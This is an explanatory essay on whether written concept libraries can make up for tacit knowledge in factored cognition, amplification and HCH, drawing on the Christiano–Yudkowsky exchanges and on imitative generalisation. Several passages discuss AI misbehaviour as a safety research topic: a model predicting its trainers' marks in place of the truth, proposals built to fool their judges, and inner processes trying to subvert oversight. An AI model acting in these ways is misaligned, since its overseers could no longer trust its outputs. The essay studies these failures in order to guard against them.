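# Writing tacit knowledge down as shared concept libraries for reasoners with short contexts

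## Why reasoners with short contexts might need a concept library

Some proposals for overseeing advanced AI systems split a hard problem among many short-context reasoners, which may be people or calls to a language model. Each one reads only a little and works for a few minutes or at most a day, then a new one with no memory of the earlier work takes over. This makes the reasoning easier to record and check. However, much expert thinking relies on concepts that take months or years to learn, which is longer than any of these reasoners has.

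One possible remedy is a concept library, a reusable store of written definitions, rules and worked cases that many reasoners consult. It is an old and still open question whether such a store can make up for the learning that none of its readers has time to do. Philosophers argued over what skilled people can put into words long before anyone proposed to oversee AI this way, and in the 1970s and 1980s engineers tried to turn what doctors and geologists knew into rules for a computer.

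### Factored cognition, amplification and HCH

Factored cognition means solving a hard problem by splitting it into small, mostly independent tasks for short-context reasoners. Ought, the non-profit that did much of the early work on the idea, opens its project page *Factored Cognition* with a thought experiment. A person with a computer and 15 minutes can answer a fair range of questions by looking things up, calculating and weighing considerations. If the question is about a branch of physics they have never heard of, such as theories with broken supersymmetry, they would probably run out of time before learning enough to answer it well. The person is then given up to 100 assistants, who are fast copies of themselves. Each copy also has 15 minutes of subjective time, but the person receives its answer immediately. Ought calls this a one-step amplification, and the step can be repeated by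 giving each assistant 100 assistants of its own.

With the physics question, the difficulty will be that all 100 copies start out as ignorant of supersymmetry as the original, and they have to convey whatever they find out to the person at the top in a form that person can absorb in minutes.

Amplification makes a reasoner more capable by letting it hand subquestions to copies of itself. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) turned this into a method for training a model in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A human expert receives a question and passes a useful subquestion to the current model. After a fixed number of these exchanges, the expert writes an answer, and the model trains on the answers this joint system produces. At first the model answers at random, so it learns only what the expert can answer alone. Once it has learned those simple answers, the expert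 can use them to build slightly better ones, which the model then learns. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes the joint system as Amp(M), a human answering with access to a model M, and defines imitative amplification as repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M).

HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is the idealised limit of this approach. A person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, each copy has the same help, and the tree continues forever. Nobody can build HCH, but it matters as a target because this kind of training is supposed to produce a model that behaves roughly as a very large team of copies of one person would. If there are concepts that no such team could ever assemble, training a model to imitate the team gives no reason to expect the model to have them.

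### Why each worker gets so little time

The main reason not to let every worker run for a year is that machine learning needs many training examples of the behaviour it is to imitate, and people produce fewer examples the longer each one lasts. As a rough illustration, in a year of 250 working days, 1,000 people produce 12,000 month-long examples, 250,000 day-long ones, or about 8 million 15-minute ones.

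Splitting also makes the expert's part of the job simpler to learn. Christiano and colleagues tested their method on five toy problems, including finding the distance between two points in a network and repeatedly applying a shuffle of 64 items. The model needed to consult the "expert" between 6,000 and 24,000 times per problem, while training directly on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. The expert was a program hand-written to break up each problem, so the results support the claim that decompositions can be learned from relatively few consultations, but they don't show whether people can find decompositions for problems that matter.

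Oversight is another reason. Ought's later tutorial, also titled *Factored Cognition*, contrasts systems that people supervise step by step with systems that people judge only by their final results, and treats factored cognition as a precondition for step-by-step supervision. A worker who leaves after 15 minutes has little chance to build up the unrecorded understanding that comes from a year on a problem, and can pass on only what they write down, which an overseer can read.

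For language models, short tasks can also raise reliability. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had model calls solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, a little over a million. Each call made a single move, and for each move the system kept sampling calls until one answer led every other by *k* votes. If a call is right with probability *p*, and all wrong calls agree on one rival answer, the right move wins with probability

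*pᵏ* / (*pᵏ* + (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*).

With *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 4, the vote goes wrong about once in a hundred million moves, so about 99 in 100 attempts finish the puzzle. Relatively small models were enough to do this.

This result is striking, but it shows much more about execution than about learning, because Meyerson and colleagues fixed in advance what counted as a step, and mathematicians have long known how to solve the puzzle. No call required the model to learn a concept it lacked, let alone think of a new one.

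### Notes for a successor

The obvious way for workers to get around limited working time is to leave notes for one another. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes this as iteration. If each worker has 15 minutes, the first receives the problem and writes a partial answer, the next receives the problem and that partial answer, and so on for as many workers as the budget allows. The total thinking time can grow very large. The most important part of the scheme is Ought's condition that notes help only if they can be "written and read within the available time".

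Each worker needs enough time to read what came before, make some progress, and write it up for the next person. If reading takes all of that time, progress stops, and adding more workers does not restart it. Commenters on Yudkowsky (2018), *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, raised this worry. One imagined a scientist who needs a full week to digest the work so far and then vanishes, leaving a successor to do the same. Another found it plausible that large teams of scientists with a week each could safely reproduce any human intellectual progress, but doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match even one scientist with a week. These are intuitions about how much time each worker needs, and nobody in the exchange had measured it.

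The condition is even more restrictive under low-bandwidth oversight, a form of amplification in which each person sees only a few words at a time. A one-paragraph definition may be too long for them.

Ought's taxonomy includes pointers, which are labels that stand for data and that a worker can pass on without opening. Using pointers, a team can sort a list of a million items even though no member could read the whole list. Pointers help with the amount of material, but that is only part of the difficulty with concepts. A worker can forward "the method described in #3" without opening it, but anyone who wants to improve the method has to open #3 and understand it.

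As Ought points out, the team can run any program if it has both pointers and subquestions, given enough members. But it is doubtful whether people with 15 minutes each could come up with the program, or whether any of them would know what it was doing.

### The Hessian-free challenge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a persistent critic of Christiano's approach, illustrated both doubts with one example. He imagines copies of a smart agent that knows only concrete arithmetic. Each copy runs for at most one day in total, which is long enough for it to come to understand algebra. Yudkowsky asks how a system of such agents would invent Hessian-free optimisation for a neural network.

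Hessian-free optimisation trains a network by using the curvature of the error around the current weights to choose each change to them. It does this without writing out the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that records the curvature for every pair of weights. Acceleration is a fair everyday example of a second derivative along one line. But nothing in everyday life is close enough to curvature in a million directions at once, or to using a table without writing it out, for someone without calculus to design anything from the comparison.

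Yudkowsky acknowledged that the method was already out of fashion. He chose it because it lacks a simple human metaphor, and said that even with a good metaphor, people who did not understand calculus would be very unlikely to invent the method. The example therefore shows that an idea can be hard both to explain to a newcomer and to come up with in the first place.

Yudkowsky reports that Christiano set the one-day limit because running each person for a month would produce too few labelled cases to train on. Yudkowsky also rules out having the agents operate, symbol by symbol, a machine that runs a cleverer AI which none of them understands. He argues that their good intentions would then have no effect on the outcome, because they could not tell whether anyone was using the optimisation for good or ill. He calls such an organisation a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought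 experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols he doesn't understand. The challenge therefore concerns safety as well as ability, and a library that let workers produce right answers without some understanding of the work would not meet it.

Taken literally, the calculus example is dated, because a present-day language model has trained on many calculus textbooks before its first task and doesn't need to look up in a library what a derivative is. The same difficulty still arises with any concept the workers don't already know, and research at the edge of a field largely involves such concepts.

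### What a library would hold

A student who reaches a problem set halfway through a mathematics textbook has usually solved dozens of easier problems and gained a sense of which moves tend to work. Much of that sense is tacit knowledge, which is what someone can do or recognise but has not put into words, and perhaps cannot. To codify it is to put it into words, rules, formulas or code that someone else can use, so notes that only their author can apply contain very little codified knowledge.

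A concept library would collect the results in pieces small enough for a short-context reasoner to read. One entry that the agents in Yudkowsky's example would need might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | Hessian–vector product |
| Definition | Take an error function *E*, a setting *w* of the weights and a direction *v*. Find the gradient of *E* at *w*, and again at *w* + *εv* for a very small number *ε*. Subtract the first from the second and divide by *ε*. The value this approaches as *ε* shrinks to zero is the Hessian–vector product. |
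| Positive case | *E* = *x*² + 10*y*², whose gradient is (2*x*, 20*y*). At *w* = (3, 0) with *v* = (0, 1), the gradient goes from (6, 0) to (6, 20*ε*), so the product is (0, 20). |
| Near miss | Subtracting the two *errors* instead of the two gradients. At the same point this gives 10*ε*, which shrinks to 0. That is the slope along *v*, and it reveals nothing about the curvature. |
| Depends on | Gradient; direction; limit |

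Readers can use the positive case to test whether they have understood the definition, and the near miss shows a mistake that beginners are likely to make. If they don't recognise a term, they can use the list of dependencies to find what to fetch. The entry also includes the trick that gives Hessian-free optimisation its name. The method needs only Hessian-vector products, each of which takes two gradients and a subtraction, so it avoids computing the full Hessian, which has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights.

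An entry like this defines a concept, so it can help with questions that nobody has asked yet. Caching, which Ought's taxonomy mentions, is more limited because the system saves each worker's response and returns it only when the same question comes up again.

Even so, a worker who knows only arithmetic can check little more than the subtraction in the positive case. Understanding "gradient" requires derivatives, which require functions and algebra, and learning algebra alone would take the whole day. A library will satisfy Ought's condition only if its writers can divide these prerequisites so that no single worker has to learn them all. The entry also gives no guidance on when to use it. A large part of the invention was noticing that the product was worth having when the full table was out of reach.

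### Four views of the problem

Four positions on the challenge recur in the literature. The first is to write the tacit knowledge down. Christiano, answering Yudkowsky, argues that whatever people can state formally they can also spread across many workers. The second position, which draws on the philosopher Michael Polanyi and the sociologist Harry Collins, is that some of this knowledge cannot be written down. The third is that people can write most of it down, but drawing it out of experts and keeping the resulting rules in order may take more labour than the library saves. The fourth is to leave the knowledge in trained weights. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained this way may learn to treat a problem as a whole and drop the decomposition that produced its training data, which would lose some of the readable reasoning that made short workers attractive.

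## The case for distributing knowledge as written definitions

Paul Christiano, who devised amplification and HCH, answered the calculus part of Yudkowsky's challenge in the comments on *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*. He argued that calculus cannot be an example of knowledge that only a long-lived mind can use, because mathematicians have already formalised it. If people can state something formally, they can distribute it by giving different workers different pieces of the statement. On his account, intuition quickly reaches conclusions that would take a long time to derive formally, and amplification has enough workers to do the formal derivation.

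For example, a quick student adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100 may notice that they form 50 pairs, each adding up to 101, so the total is 5,050. A relay of 99 workers who can only add two numbers at a time would reach the same total more slowly. But nobody in the relay would learn the pairing trick, so the next sum would take them just as long. If someone noticed the pattern and wrote a library entry giving the total of the first *n* whole numbers as *n*(*n* + 1)/2, later workers could use the formula instead of repeating the relay.

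Christiano stressed that a team has to split up the knowledge as well as the work. His example was a theory on which reality is the only thing that satisfies two constraints, A and B. One worker can be responsible for A and another for B. Someone who wants to test a prediction against the theory asks both workers and never needs to have the whole theory in mind. Mathematicians do something similar in joint projects when they prove separate lemmas from shared definitions.

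He then asked his critics for an example of understanding from modern science that would let one long-lived person answer questions that many short-lived people could not answer by sharing that understanding among them.

This is a fair request, but the claim it defends applies only to knowledge that people can formalise, and it remains open how much of a working scientist's knowledge that includes. Christiano also agreed that amplification does no better than letting one person think for as long as they like. He expects that even people who each have little time would eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions that matter.

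### Running a method and inventing it

Hessian-free optimisation is a good test of the argument, because its formal statement is short. Let *g* be the gradient at the current weights and *H* the Hessian. The method looks for the change *p* to the weights that makes *g*·*p* + ½ *p*·(*Hp*) as small as possible, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. This expression approximates how much the error will change. A standard recipe, the conjugate gradient method, starts with *p* = 0 and keeps two other lists of numbers, a remainder *r* and a direction *v*, which both start out equal to −*g*. Each round consists of four small jobs:

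1. Find *Hv* in the way the sample library entry describes.
2. Divide *r*·*r* by *v*·(*Hv*) to get a step length *α*.
3. Add *αv* to *p*, and subtract *αHv* from *r*.
4. Divide the new *r*·*r* by the old one, multiply *v* by the result and add the new *r*. This is the next direction.

For the error function in that entry, *x*² + 10*y*², two rounds starting from the point (3, 1) give *p* = (−3, −1), which leads exactly to the lowest point. A different worker could do each job without knowing what curvature is. They could estimate the gradient with arithmetic alone, by changing one weight slightly, recalculating the error, subtracting and dividing.

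With a million weights, that takes about a million error calculations for every gradient. Christiano accepts this kind of slowness in the full tree of workers, because during training people work through only a few of its nodes at a time and the model learns to do the work of the rest.

So Christiano is right about running the method, but Yudkowsky asked how the workers would invent it. Christiano answers that they could search for it. Where one person would solve a problem with a flash of insight, a large team can generate a great many proposals of the kind people come up with and evaluate each one. If one proposal in ten million is good, the team will need about ten million tries on average. A commenter objected that some problems offer no obvious way to divide the possible solutions so that the team covers them all. Christiano replied that the workers could pick at random.

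He acknowledged that this replaces the problem of finding a good solution with the problem of judging solutions securely. A search that large may also turn up a bad proposal that is very good at fooling its judges. Hessian-free optimisation is fairly easy to judge because the team can try it on a small network. A proposed research direction that would take years to produce results is much harder to judge, and the workers judging it may need the concepts they lack.

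### A manual written in advance

Somebody also has to decide how to divide each question. We can picture the person at each node of HCH in at least three ways, and who makes that decision differs greatly among them.

In the Mechanical Turk picture, named after Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, each worker is a person hired over the internet. They read a question in ordinary language, think briefly, send subquestions to other workers and combine the replies. The hope is that this is safe because the workers have good intentions, reason in ways other people can follow, and send messages that others can monitor. But nobody has planned the work as a whole, and a large enough team might hand control to an unsafe process without noticing.

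In the Lookup Table picture of HCH, the "human" is a call to a table. To build the table, a team of safety researchers lists 100 million questions that they believe cover all human reasoning. For each question, they write down the subquestions to ask and a short piece of code that combines the answers.

In the Overseer's Manual approach, the researchers write a manual on how to divide questions, test it on people like the intended workers, and monitor the workers who use it. A worker with the manual is in effect a compressed version of the table. Similarly, a trained translator can produce the German for any ten-word English sentence, even though nobody could write out all the translations in advance, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ strings of ten words.

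Suppose a worker receives the question "What action does the user want me to take?" An obvious way to divide it is to ask first what the user's values are, and then which action is best according to those values. A good manual would warn against this, because the team would end up optimising for a rough and possibly wrong guess at those values. A worker with 15 minutes seems very unlikely to discover this problem alone, but a manual can explain it in a few sentences.

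A manual can also keep the meanings of terms consistent. If each worker understands a term slightly differently, the errors build up along a chain of workers. For example, if each handover preserves the meaning 98% of the time, a chain of 20 handovers preserves it only about two-thirds of the time. Shared definitions and examples reduce this drift, and they are the part of the manual closest to a concept library.

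Wei Dai, who has commented at length on Christiano's approach, pointed out a serious drawback. Having an AI learn from human reasoning was attractive partly because people cope fairly well with unforeseen problems. If the workers merely unpack what the manual's authors thought of in advance, the authors must once again notice and solve every critical problem of reasoning before anyone builds the system.

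This objection is partly right. A table needs some way of resolving every mistake, which could take a great deal of work. A worker with a manual can do somewhat better, for example by noticing a typing error in a question and answering what the sender meant. Whoever writes the table can get some of the same robustness by adding misspelt versions of each question, or a thousand sanity checks. A compact formal theory of good reasoning leaves less room for this kind of redundancy, but its writers still need processes that can catch any way the reasoning might go wrong.

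The typing error is an easy case because the worker already knows the word the sender meant. If the manual lacks a concept the worker has never met, there may be nothing on the page that looks wrong. Whoever writes the manual must therefore either foresee the concept or include a procedure for forming new ones, and the second option brings back the problem of invention.

### When a worker sees only a few words

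How much a worker can notice depends on how much they see. In high-bandwidth oversight, a worker has between 15 minutes and a day and may read as much of the material as time allows. In low-bandwidth oversight, every question and reply a worker reads must come from a fixed, finite set of possible inputs. The worker can pass along other material only as pointers.

This restriction is for security. A message, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat, might corrupt the person who reads it. The more copies of a worker a system uses, the more likely one of them is to receive such a message, and that copy can then send it to others. If the set of possible inputs is small enough, designers have some hope of checking that none of them would corrupt a worker.

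Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ inputs would probably be safe and that a set of 10³⁰ probably would not. That range corresponds to roughly 10 to 38 words of typical English, because ordinary sentences are fairly predictable. A worker who had to cope with any combination of words from a vocabulary of 10,000 could read only two to seven words, since two words already give 10,000² = 10⁸ possibilities.

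The lower limit is also the size of the table in the Lookup Table picture. At that size, someone could in principle record the worker's response to every possible input and replace the worker with the table. So a task that no such table can do is also beyond a team of these low-bandwidth workers.

This makes heavy demands on written concepts, because people often rely on tacit knowledge when they look at a whole sentence or picture, and a worker who sees seven words has little chance to do so. Christiano accepts that such a team would translate less well than a person who reads the entire text, and suggests that the team could learn to safely use outside human translators.

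Christiano is more hopeful about recognising pictures. In a game inspired by the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving, two debaters try to convince a judge about what an image shows. One might say that it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then that two lines meeting at about 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. If the debaters come to disagree about a single pixel, the judge can look at it. After playing three rounds, Christiano believed that the honest debater wins quite easily, and that a team could follow the same chain of claims in reverse, from pixels up to "cat".

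Three rounds are very little evidence. The debaters in the game also see the whole image, so they can recognise the cat first and find reasons afterwards. The game suggests that people can break a correct answer into checkable pieces, which is useful for oversight. It is much weaker evidence that workers who had only ever seen pixels would arrive at the answer.

### What reading a library costs

Under high-bandwidth oversight, workers can read full definitions, but doing so takes up working time. A token, the unit of text a language model processes, is about three quarters of an English word. For illustration, suppose a definition takes 200 tokens, its name takes 3, and a project uses the concept ten times.

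| Arrangement | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Write out the definition at every use | 10 × 200 = 2,000 |
| Store the definition once and write its name at every use | 200 + (10 × 3) = 230 |
| Ten fresh readers each meet the name and open the definition | 10 × (3 + 200) = 2,030 |

The library makes the text almost nine times shorter, but ten new readers who each use the concept once still read slightly more than if every author had repeated the definition. The library reduces reading only for those who stay and reuse the concept. Someone who uses it ten times reads 23 tokens per use, while a newcomer who uses it once reads 203. Storing the definition in one place is still useful because everyone reads the same wording and a single correction reaches all of them, but a system that replaces its workers every few minutes loses most of the reduction in reading.

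Suppose a task depends on 400 definitions and each takes two minutes to read and understand. Reading them all takes 13 hours and 20 minutes. A worker with a 40-hour week spends a third of it reading and has more than 26 hours left to apply the concepts. A worker with eight hours can read only 240 definitions, and one with ten minutes can read only five, which leaves neither any time to apply them.

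The outlook for short-lived workers may be better than these totals suggest. If the team can divide the task so that each step needs only two of the 400 definitions, a ten-minute worker reads for four minutes and works for six. That outlook depends on the largest number of unfamiliar concepts that any single step needs, including the concepts that those definitions depend on. A newcomer needs an hour to understand an entry that depends on a chain of 30 others.

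For a language model, the limit has little to do with reading speed. Many current models can take in all 400 definitions, about 80,000 tokens, at once. A designer who allows this gets a more capable worker but loses some of the advantage of small steps that an overseer can easily check.

### A week or half an hour

In the comments on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, one commenter argued that some problems, such as working out how to upload a human brain to a computer, need the equivalent of at least a year of one competent scientist's reasoning. Christiano asked whether this meant that 100,000 scientists with a week each, working one after another, could not match one scientist with a year.

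He did not see how that could be true of brain uploading, and divided up the problem to show why. Different people can consider different approaches. Judging one approach means checking many separate constraints and building models of the relevant phenomena, and each model requires someone to compare several hypotheses with many observations. He granted that splitting the problem loses some work. He could also imagine exceptions where a problem needs unusual creativity or complex concepts that someone has to handle intuitively. Another possible exception was when low-bandwidth workers each receive fewer than 100 bits of input, where 100 bits corresponds to about 10³⁰ possibilities.

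The commenter, who trusted scientists with a week each but not scientists with ten minutes, agreed with this breakdown. The difference was whether they had time to catch up. With a week, each scientist might spend a day or two absorbing everything the team had learned so far and use the remaining days to add something. The commenter thought they could not do this in half an hour.

The commenter compared these workers to generations of alchemists, who could each learn only so much in a lifetime and partly overcame this limit by leaving their best insights to their successors. Alchemists made slow progress even though each may have had around 30 years to think. The commenter expected the limits to be far tighter for someone with 30 minutes.

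The two nearly agreed about workers who have a week, but left open the case of workers who have half an hour and read normally. Christiano's examples show that a large problem has many parts, but not how many concepts a worker needs to handle one part well. Checking whether an observation fits a hypothesis about neurons may take two definitions or two hundred. Nobody in the exchange had counted them for any real problem, and doing so would help settle the question more than further intuitions about teams of scientists would.

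### Human transistors

If no worker can absorb the concepts, the team can still follow rules for handling them, as the workers in the Hessian-free example do. The same commenter called such people "human transistors". The commenter's argument started from brain uploading, which seemed to need a year of reasoning in which new knowledge builds on earlier knowledge. If no worker has any of that knowledge in their head, the reasoning happens in a kind of virtual machine made of workers, much as an ant colony can do things that no ant understands. The workers don't know how to make such a machine safe. Either they recognise this and refuse to run it, or they run it anyway and their good intentions don't affect the result, as in Yudkowsky's Chinese Room Bureaucracy.

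Christiano agreed that well-meaning workers can carry out harmful optimisation without knowing it, and that this would leave his approach with the problem it started with. But he wants to begin with weak agents that are not pursuing anything harmful, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing harmful optimisation, and repeat the process. His case for safety never relied on good parts automatically making a good whole. He thinks systems go wrong because of specific optimisation pressures, which designers can look for and remove.

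He also saw that the formalisation argument runs into this problem. If workers manipulate a theory by rule and find that it predicts well, they still need some way to tell whether it contains a process with aims of its own. He answers that such a process has to think about how to subvert the system, and that a team can catch those thoughts if it can divide up the task of understanding them. Because the inspectors need only the kinds of search that the process itself carries out, he expects this inspection to be easier than the original problem, which would keep the checking from being circular.

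This makes the inspectors the ones who need the library most. They have to read it and absorb the concepts, while the workers who calculate can follow rules blindly as long as the inspectors understand what the rules are doing.

Another commenter noted that ordinary companies produce things no employee could produce alone, and usually don't go wildly wrong, because executives have a fairly good idea of the whole picture and middle managers watch the details. An executive can work with a coarse description of each department because somebody below knows what it stands for. A library might support something similar, with short summaries for people near the top of the tree and fuller entries for people near the bottom. The comparison is limited, though, because executives stay in their jobs for years, unlike reasoners with short contexts.

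This is an empirical question, and Christiano told Yudkowsky that the obvious way to settle it was to run the experiment. A defender of the approach in the same thread saw a good chance that people with moderate training could learn to break even the design of Hessian-free optimisation into tiny pieces without acting as human transistors, and hoped for good demonstrations within one or two years. For hard tasks, an ordinary person might fill in some parts provisionally, and the team would work out those parts in detail only if somebody challenged them.

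Two years later, when a reader asked whether the demonstrations had appeared, the same defender said they had not. The defender was still happy with the progress but said it had been much slower than hoped, even on physics problems they considered easier than the Hessian-free case. The missed forecast should lower confidence in the view that people only need a little practice to divide such work into small pieces, though it doesn't show that the task is impossible.

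### State that is too wide to pass on

Another commenter doubted that a worker could hand over everything the next one needs. This is easy in some procedures, such as the simplex algorithm, a standard way of finding the best plan under linear constraints. The algorithm keeps all its progress in one table of numbers, so a new worker can take the table, carry out one step and pass it on. In harder searches, the worker also relies on where they have already looked and on earlier judgements about what seemed promising. The commenter called this "wide" state and suspected that creative science and engineering depend on it.

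In a search through the possible moves in a game, each worker can take one position, ask other workers about the positions that follow from it, and report a value back. This works well if the branches are independent. But if a discovery in one branch should change how workers search another, they need to send messages between branches.

Christiano replied that the team can spread a wide state over many workers, as it does with the parts of a theory. He called it an open question whether this works in general. In place of messages between branches, a worker who needs another branch's result can ask a subquestion that reruns that whole branch. This is correct in principle but can be extremely wasteful. For example, if the workers at every level of a ten-level tree must rerun one neighbouring branch of the same size, the work doubles at each level and grows about a thousandfold.

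A shared library would be a much more efficient way to pass results between branches. A worker who discovers that a certain kind of move always loses can write this down once for workers in every other branch to read. But the library holds only the lessons that someone has noticed and managed to put into words. A sense that one line of attack is more promising than another, built up over a hundred failed attempts, might never reach it.

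### Skills stored only in a brain

This worry is strongest for skills that nobody can extract from the person who has them. Christiano defines an "obstruction" to amplification as a division of all possible policies (ways of responding to inputs) into a lower and a higher group, such that amplifying a policy in the lower group never yields one at least as good as any policy in the higher group. If the starting policy is in the lower group, repeated amplification will not get past the obstruction.

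He credits Wei Dai with the following example. Suppose a person has practised a task for years and learned a good method that exists only in the connections of their brain. They can use it only when they see the same kinds of input they learned from. A radiologist, for instance, may recognise a tumour in a whole scan but not in a few pixels at a time. Under low-bandwidth oversight, no worker sees a whole scan, so the team can't use the skill even though every worker has it. A scientist may likewise need to hold an entire hypothesis in mind to use their training.

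*Intuition*, an essay on factored cognition, argues that this problem is much more general. It describes a person's abilities as a "cognitive library" of primitives, which are mental operations whose steps the person cannot observe, such as catching a ball or knowing at once what 8 times 5 is. On this view, all thinking consists of hidden steps, and people speak of intuition when they cannot explain the result afterwards. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who reportedly saw at once that the answer to a hard problem must be a certain continued fraction, had a primitive that almost nobody else has.

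Mathematical intuition is a problem for Christiano's account, which treats intuition as a faster way to reach the same conclusions as explicit reasoning. A mathematician who feels sure that a conjecture is true may find a short proof two minutes later, but the proof is not what made them sure. If they put the proof in a library, a reader can use it to check the conjecture, but it may not help that reader guess which conjecture to try next.

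According to *Intuition*, people acquire new primitives through talent and long experience. The essay says the popular figure of 10,000 hours to master a field is probably not literally true, but concludes that anything of that order is out of reach for HCH. Although 40,000 workers with 15 minutes each have 10,000 hours in total, each worker starts from the beginning, and nothing in their brains carries over to the next. A team that begins with an expert has many primitives from the start but can hardly add to them.

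Christiano concedes that amplification cannot extract such a skill, but replies that the team can relearn it from scratch. If the skill depends on facts about the world, the team will need data from the world, and he never expected amplification to work without such data. He wants amplification to provide a good general way of turning data into behaviour. In the radiologist's case, the team would receive the scans and the later diagnoses and work out for itself how to tell which patients had tumours.

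This works only if a person who has never trained on the task is still "universal", meaning roughly that enough copies of them, with enough data, could reach any level of ability. Christiano presents this as the real question about HCH, and he does not prove in this exchange that such a person is universal.

In practice, some of the data may also no longer exist, because an expert learned from thousands of cases that nobody recorded and from seeing what happened after their own mistakes. Learning is also partly a skill. A good student of scans knows which differences are worth noticing, and may not be able to state this knowledge either.

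With enough data and time, the team could probably relearn the skill by training a neural network by hand, with each worker adjusting a few numbers according to a rule. But the skill would then consist of millions of numbers that none of them could understand, and the workers would be human transistors again. Relearning from data helps with oversight only if the team can find a version of the skill that people can read and check.

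## Imitative generalisation: searching for a written guide that people can use and check

One proposal is to have a computer search for that readable version. *Learning the prior* (Christiano, 2020) describes a training method that searches for a written guide, scoring each candidate by how believable people find it and how well they can use it to predict cases whose answers they can already check. People then use the best guide on new cases. Because the search proposes the wording, the method doesn't need an expert who can say what they know. Beth Barnes explained a simplified version in 2021 under the name imitative generalisation.

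Suppose D is a set of forecasting questions from the last few years, each with its outcome, and D′ is a set of questions about the coming years. The usual approach is to fit a neural network to D and run it on D′. But many networks fit D about equally well, and which one training produces depends on details such as which is easiest to reach by small changes to the weights. These biases in training act as the network's prior, meaning the assumptions built in before it is trained on any data. Christiano argues that this prior is nothing like the beliefs of a sensible person who had studied D, so the network may generalise to D′ in ways people would not endorse.

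In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Barnes raised the more specific worry that a network might score well on D by predicting what its trainers will mark as correct. If D contains mistakes, such a network matches even the mistaken labels, while an accurate model of the world doesn't, so training favours the network that predicts its trainers' marks. Nobody knows how that network will answer questions its trainers can't mark.

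### How the method works

Christiano starts from easier cases. If D and D′ are both small, a person can study D and then answer every question in D′ without machine learning. If D′ is too large, people can answer a random sample of it, and a model can learn to predict how they would answer the rest. The model is only used on questions from the same pool as its training questions, where neural networks are most reliable.

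The hard case is when D contains billions of examples and each person has time to read a few pages. Those pages are the guide, *z*. For forecasting, it might contain a few methods for extending trends, some background assumptions, and estimates such as a range for how many people one infected person infects. The full procedure is:

1. A search proposes a guide *z*.
2. People judge how plausible the guide is. One model learns to predict these judgements, which gives prior(*z*).
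3. People read the guide and a single question *x*, and give the probability of each answer *y* on the assumption that the guide is true. A second model learns to predict these replies, which gives P(*y* | *x*, *z*).
4. Using both models, the search looks for the guide with the highest value of log prior(*z*) + Σ log P(*y* | *x*, *z*), where the sum runs over every question and answer in D. As it reaches new guides, people judge some of those too, and both models train on the new replies.
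5. People use the winning guide to answer a random sample of D′. A last model learns to predict their answers and handles the rest.

The first term is higher for guides that people find believable, and the second is higher for guides that lead them to put a high probability on the right answer. For the search, people only need to say how much more plausible one guide is than another, not state an absolute probability for a whole guide.

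No one has to think about more than one case at a time, so the work suits short-context reasoners. By Bayes' rule, ranking guides by the total gives the same order that a perfectly consistent person would give after studying all of D. The search therefore replaces reading all of D, which nobody has time to do. Whoever writes an Overseer's Manual has to foresee what its users will need, but a guide found by this search could describe a pattern in D that nobody had noticed.

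### Huskies on snow

Barnes's main example is labelling photos of dogs by breed. The workers know what dogs are but can't tell the breeds apart, and there are no books on the subject. They have a labelled set of photos, D, in which every husky happens to be standing on snow. In the unlabelled set, D′, some of the huskies are on grass.

Two guides fit D equally well. One describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf. The other tells workers to answer "husky" whenever the bottom half of the photo is mostly white. A neural network may well learn the second rule, and would then misclassify huskies on grass. People who know anything about animals find the first guide far more believable, because they know that a dog's breed doesn't depend on the ground beneath it.

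Suppose workers give the right label a probability of 0.90 on every training photo, whichever guide they use. The second term is then the same for both guides. If people judge the wolf-like description to be 100 times as plausible as the other, its total is higher by the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6 nats (the unit of natural logarithms), so it is chosen.

But that lead is small. Suppose the snow rule is a little easier to apply, so that workers using it give the right label a probability of 0.95. The rule gains about 0.054 nats per photo on the better guide and overtakes it after 86 photos. With thousands of photos, people's judgement of plausibility can decide between guides that fit almost equally well, but it can't overcome a steady difference in fit unless people consider one guide practically impossible. This matters for Barnes's worry about mistakes in the data, because a guide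 that reproduces the mistakes fits better than one that doesn't.

Barnes points out that this task doesn't need the method, because someone could give the workers a dog book or let them look through D and make their own notes. The method is for cases where the link between what people see and the right answer is too complicated for them to work out from a few examples.

### Tacit knowledge as a measurable loss

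The second term also gives a way to measure what a text fails to convey. Suppose, again as an illustration, that people give the right label a probability of 0.70 with the best text anyone can find, and 0.95 with some other kind of guide, such as a neural network with notes on its parts. The text then scores ln(0.95 / 0.70), or about 0.305 nats, lower on each label, and 305 nats lower over 1,000 labels. The text would score higher overall only if people found it more than 10¹³² times as plausible as the other guide.

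So we can start without first settling whether a skill can be put into words. If a skilled eye for dogs can't be, readers of any text will keep making errors that users of the other guide avoid.

A gap of 305 nats could mean that no text conveys the skill, or that the search hasn't yet found the text that does. The gap also depends on who is reading, since a vet might reach 0.85 with a text that gets a newcomer only to 0.70.

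Christiano acknowledges that someone who reads a few pages about D won't forecast as well as someone who has spent years practising on it, and that the basic method therefore reaches human level only in a restricted sense.

Some evidence suggests that advice can speed up learning from practice. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, studied people and computer models learning 10 video games from both advice in words and their own play. Their model of a learner considers many possible accounts of how a game works, each written as a program it can run. It treats both play and advice as evidence about which account is right, and uses a language model to estimate what advice a player with given beliefs would offer. Advice helped people and models avoid risky moves and make key discoveries sooner, and people and models also successfully passed knowledge to each other.

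This is close to the reasoning behind imitative generalisation, but the learners could also play the game and find out for themselves whatever the advice left unclear. A worker who labels a photo from D′ has the guide but gets no feedback. The results of Colas and colleagues are therefore better evidence that words can shorten practice than that they can replace it.

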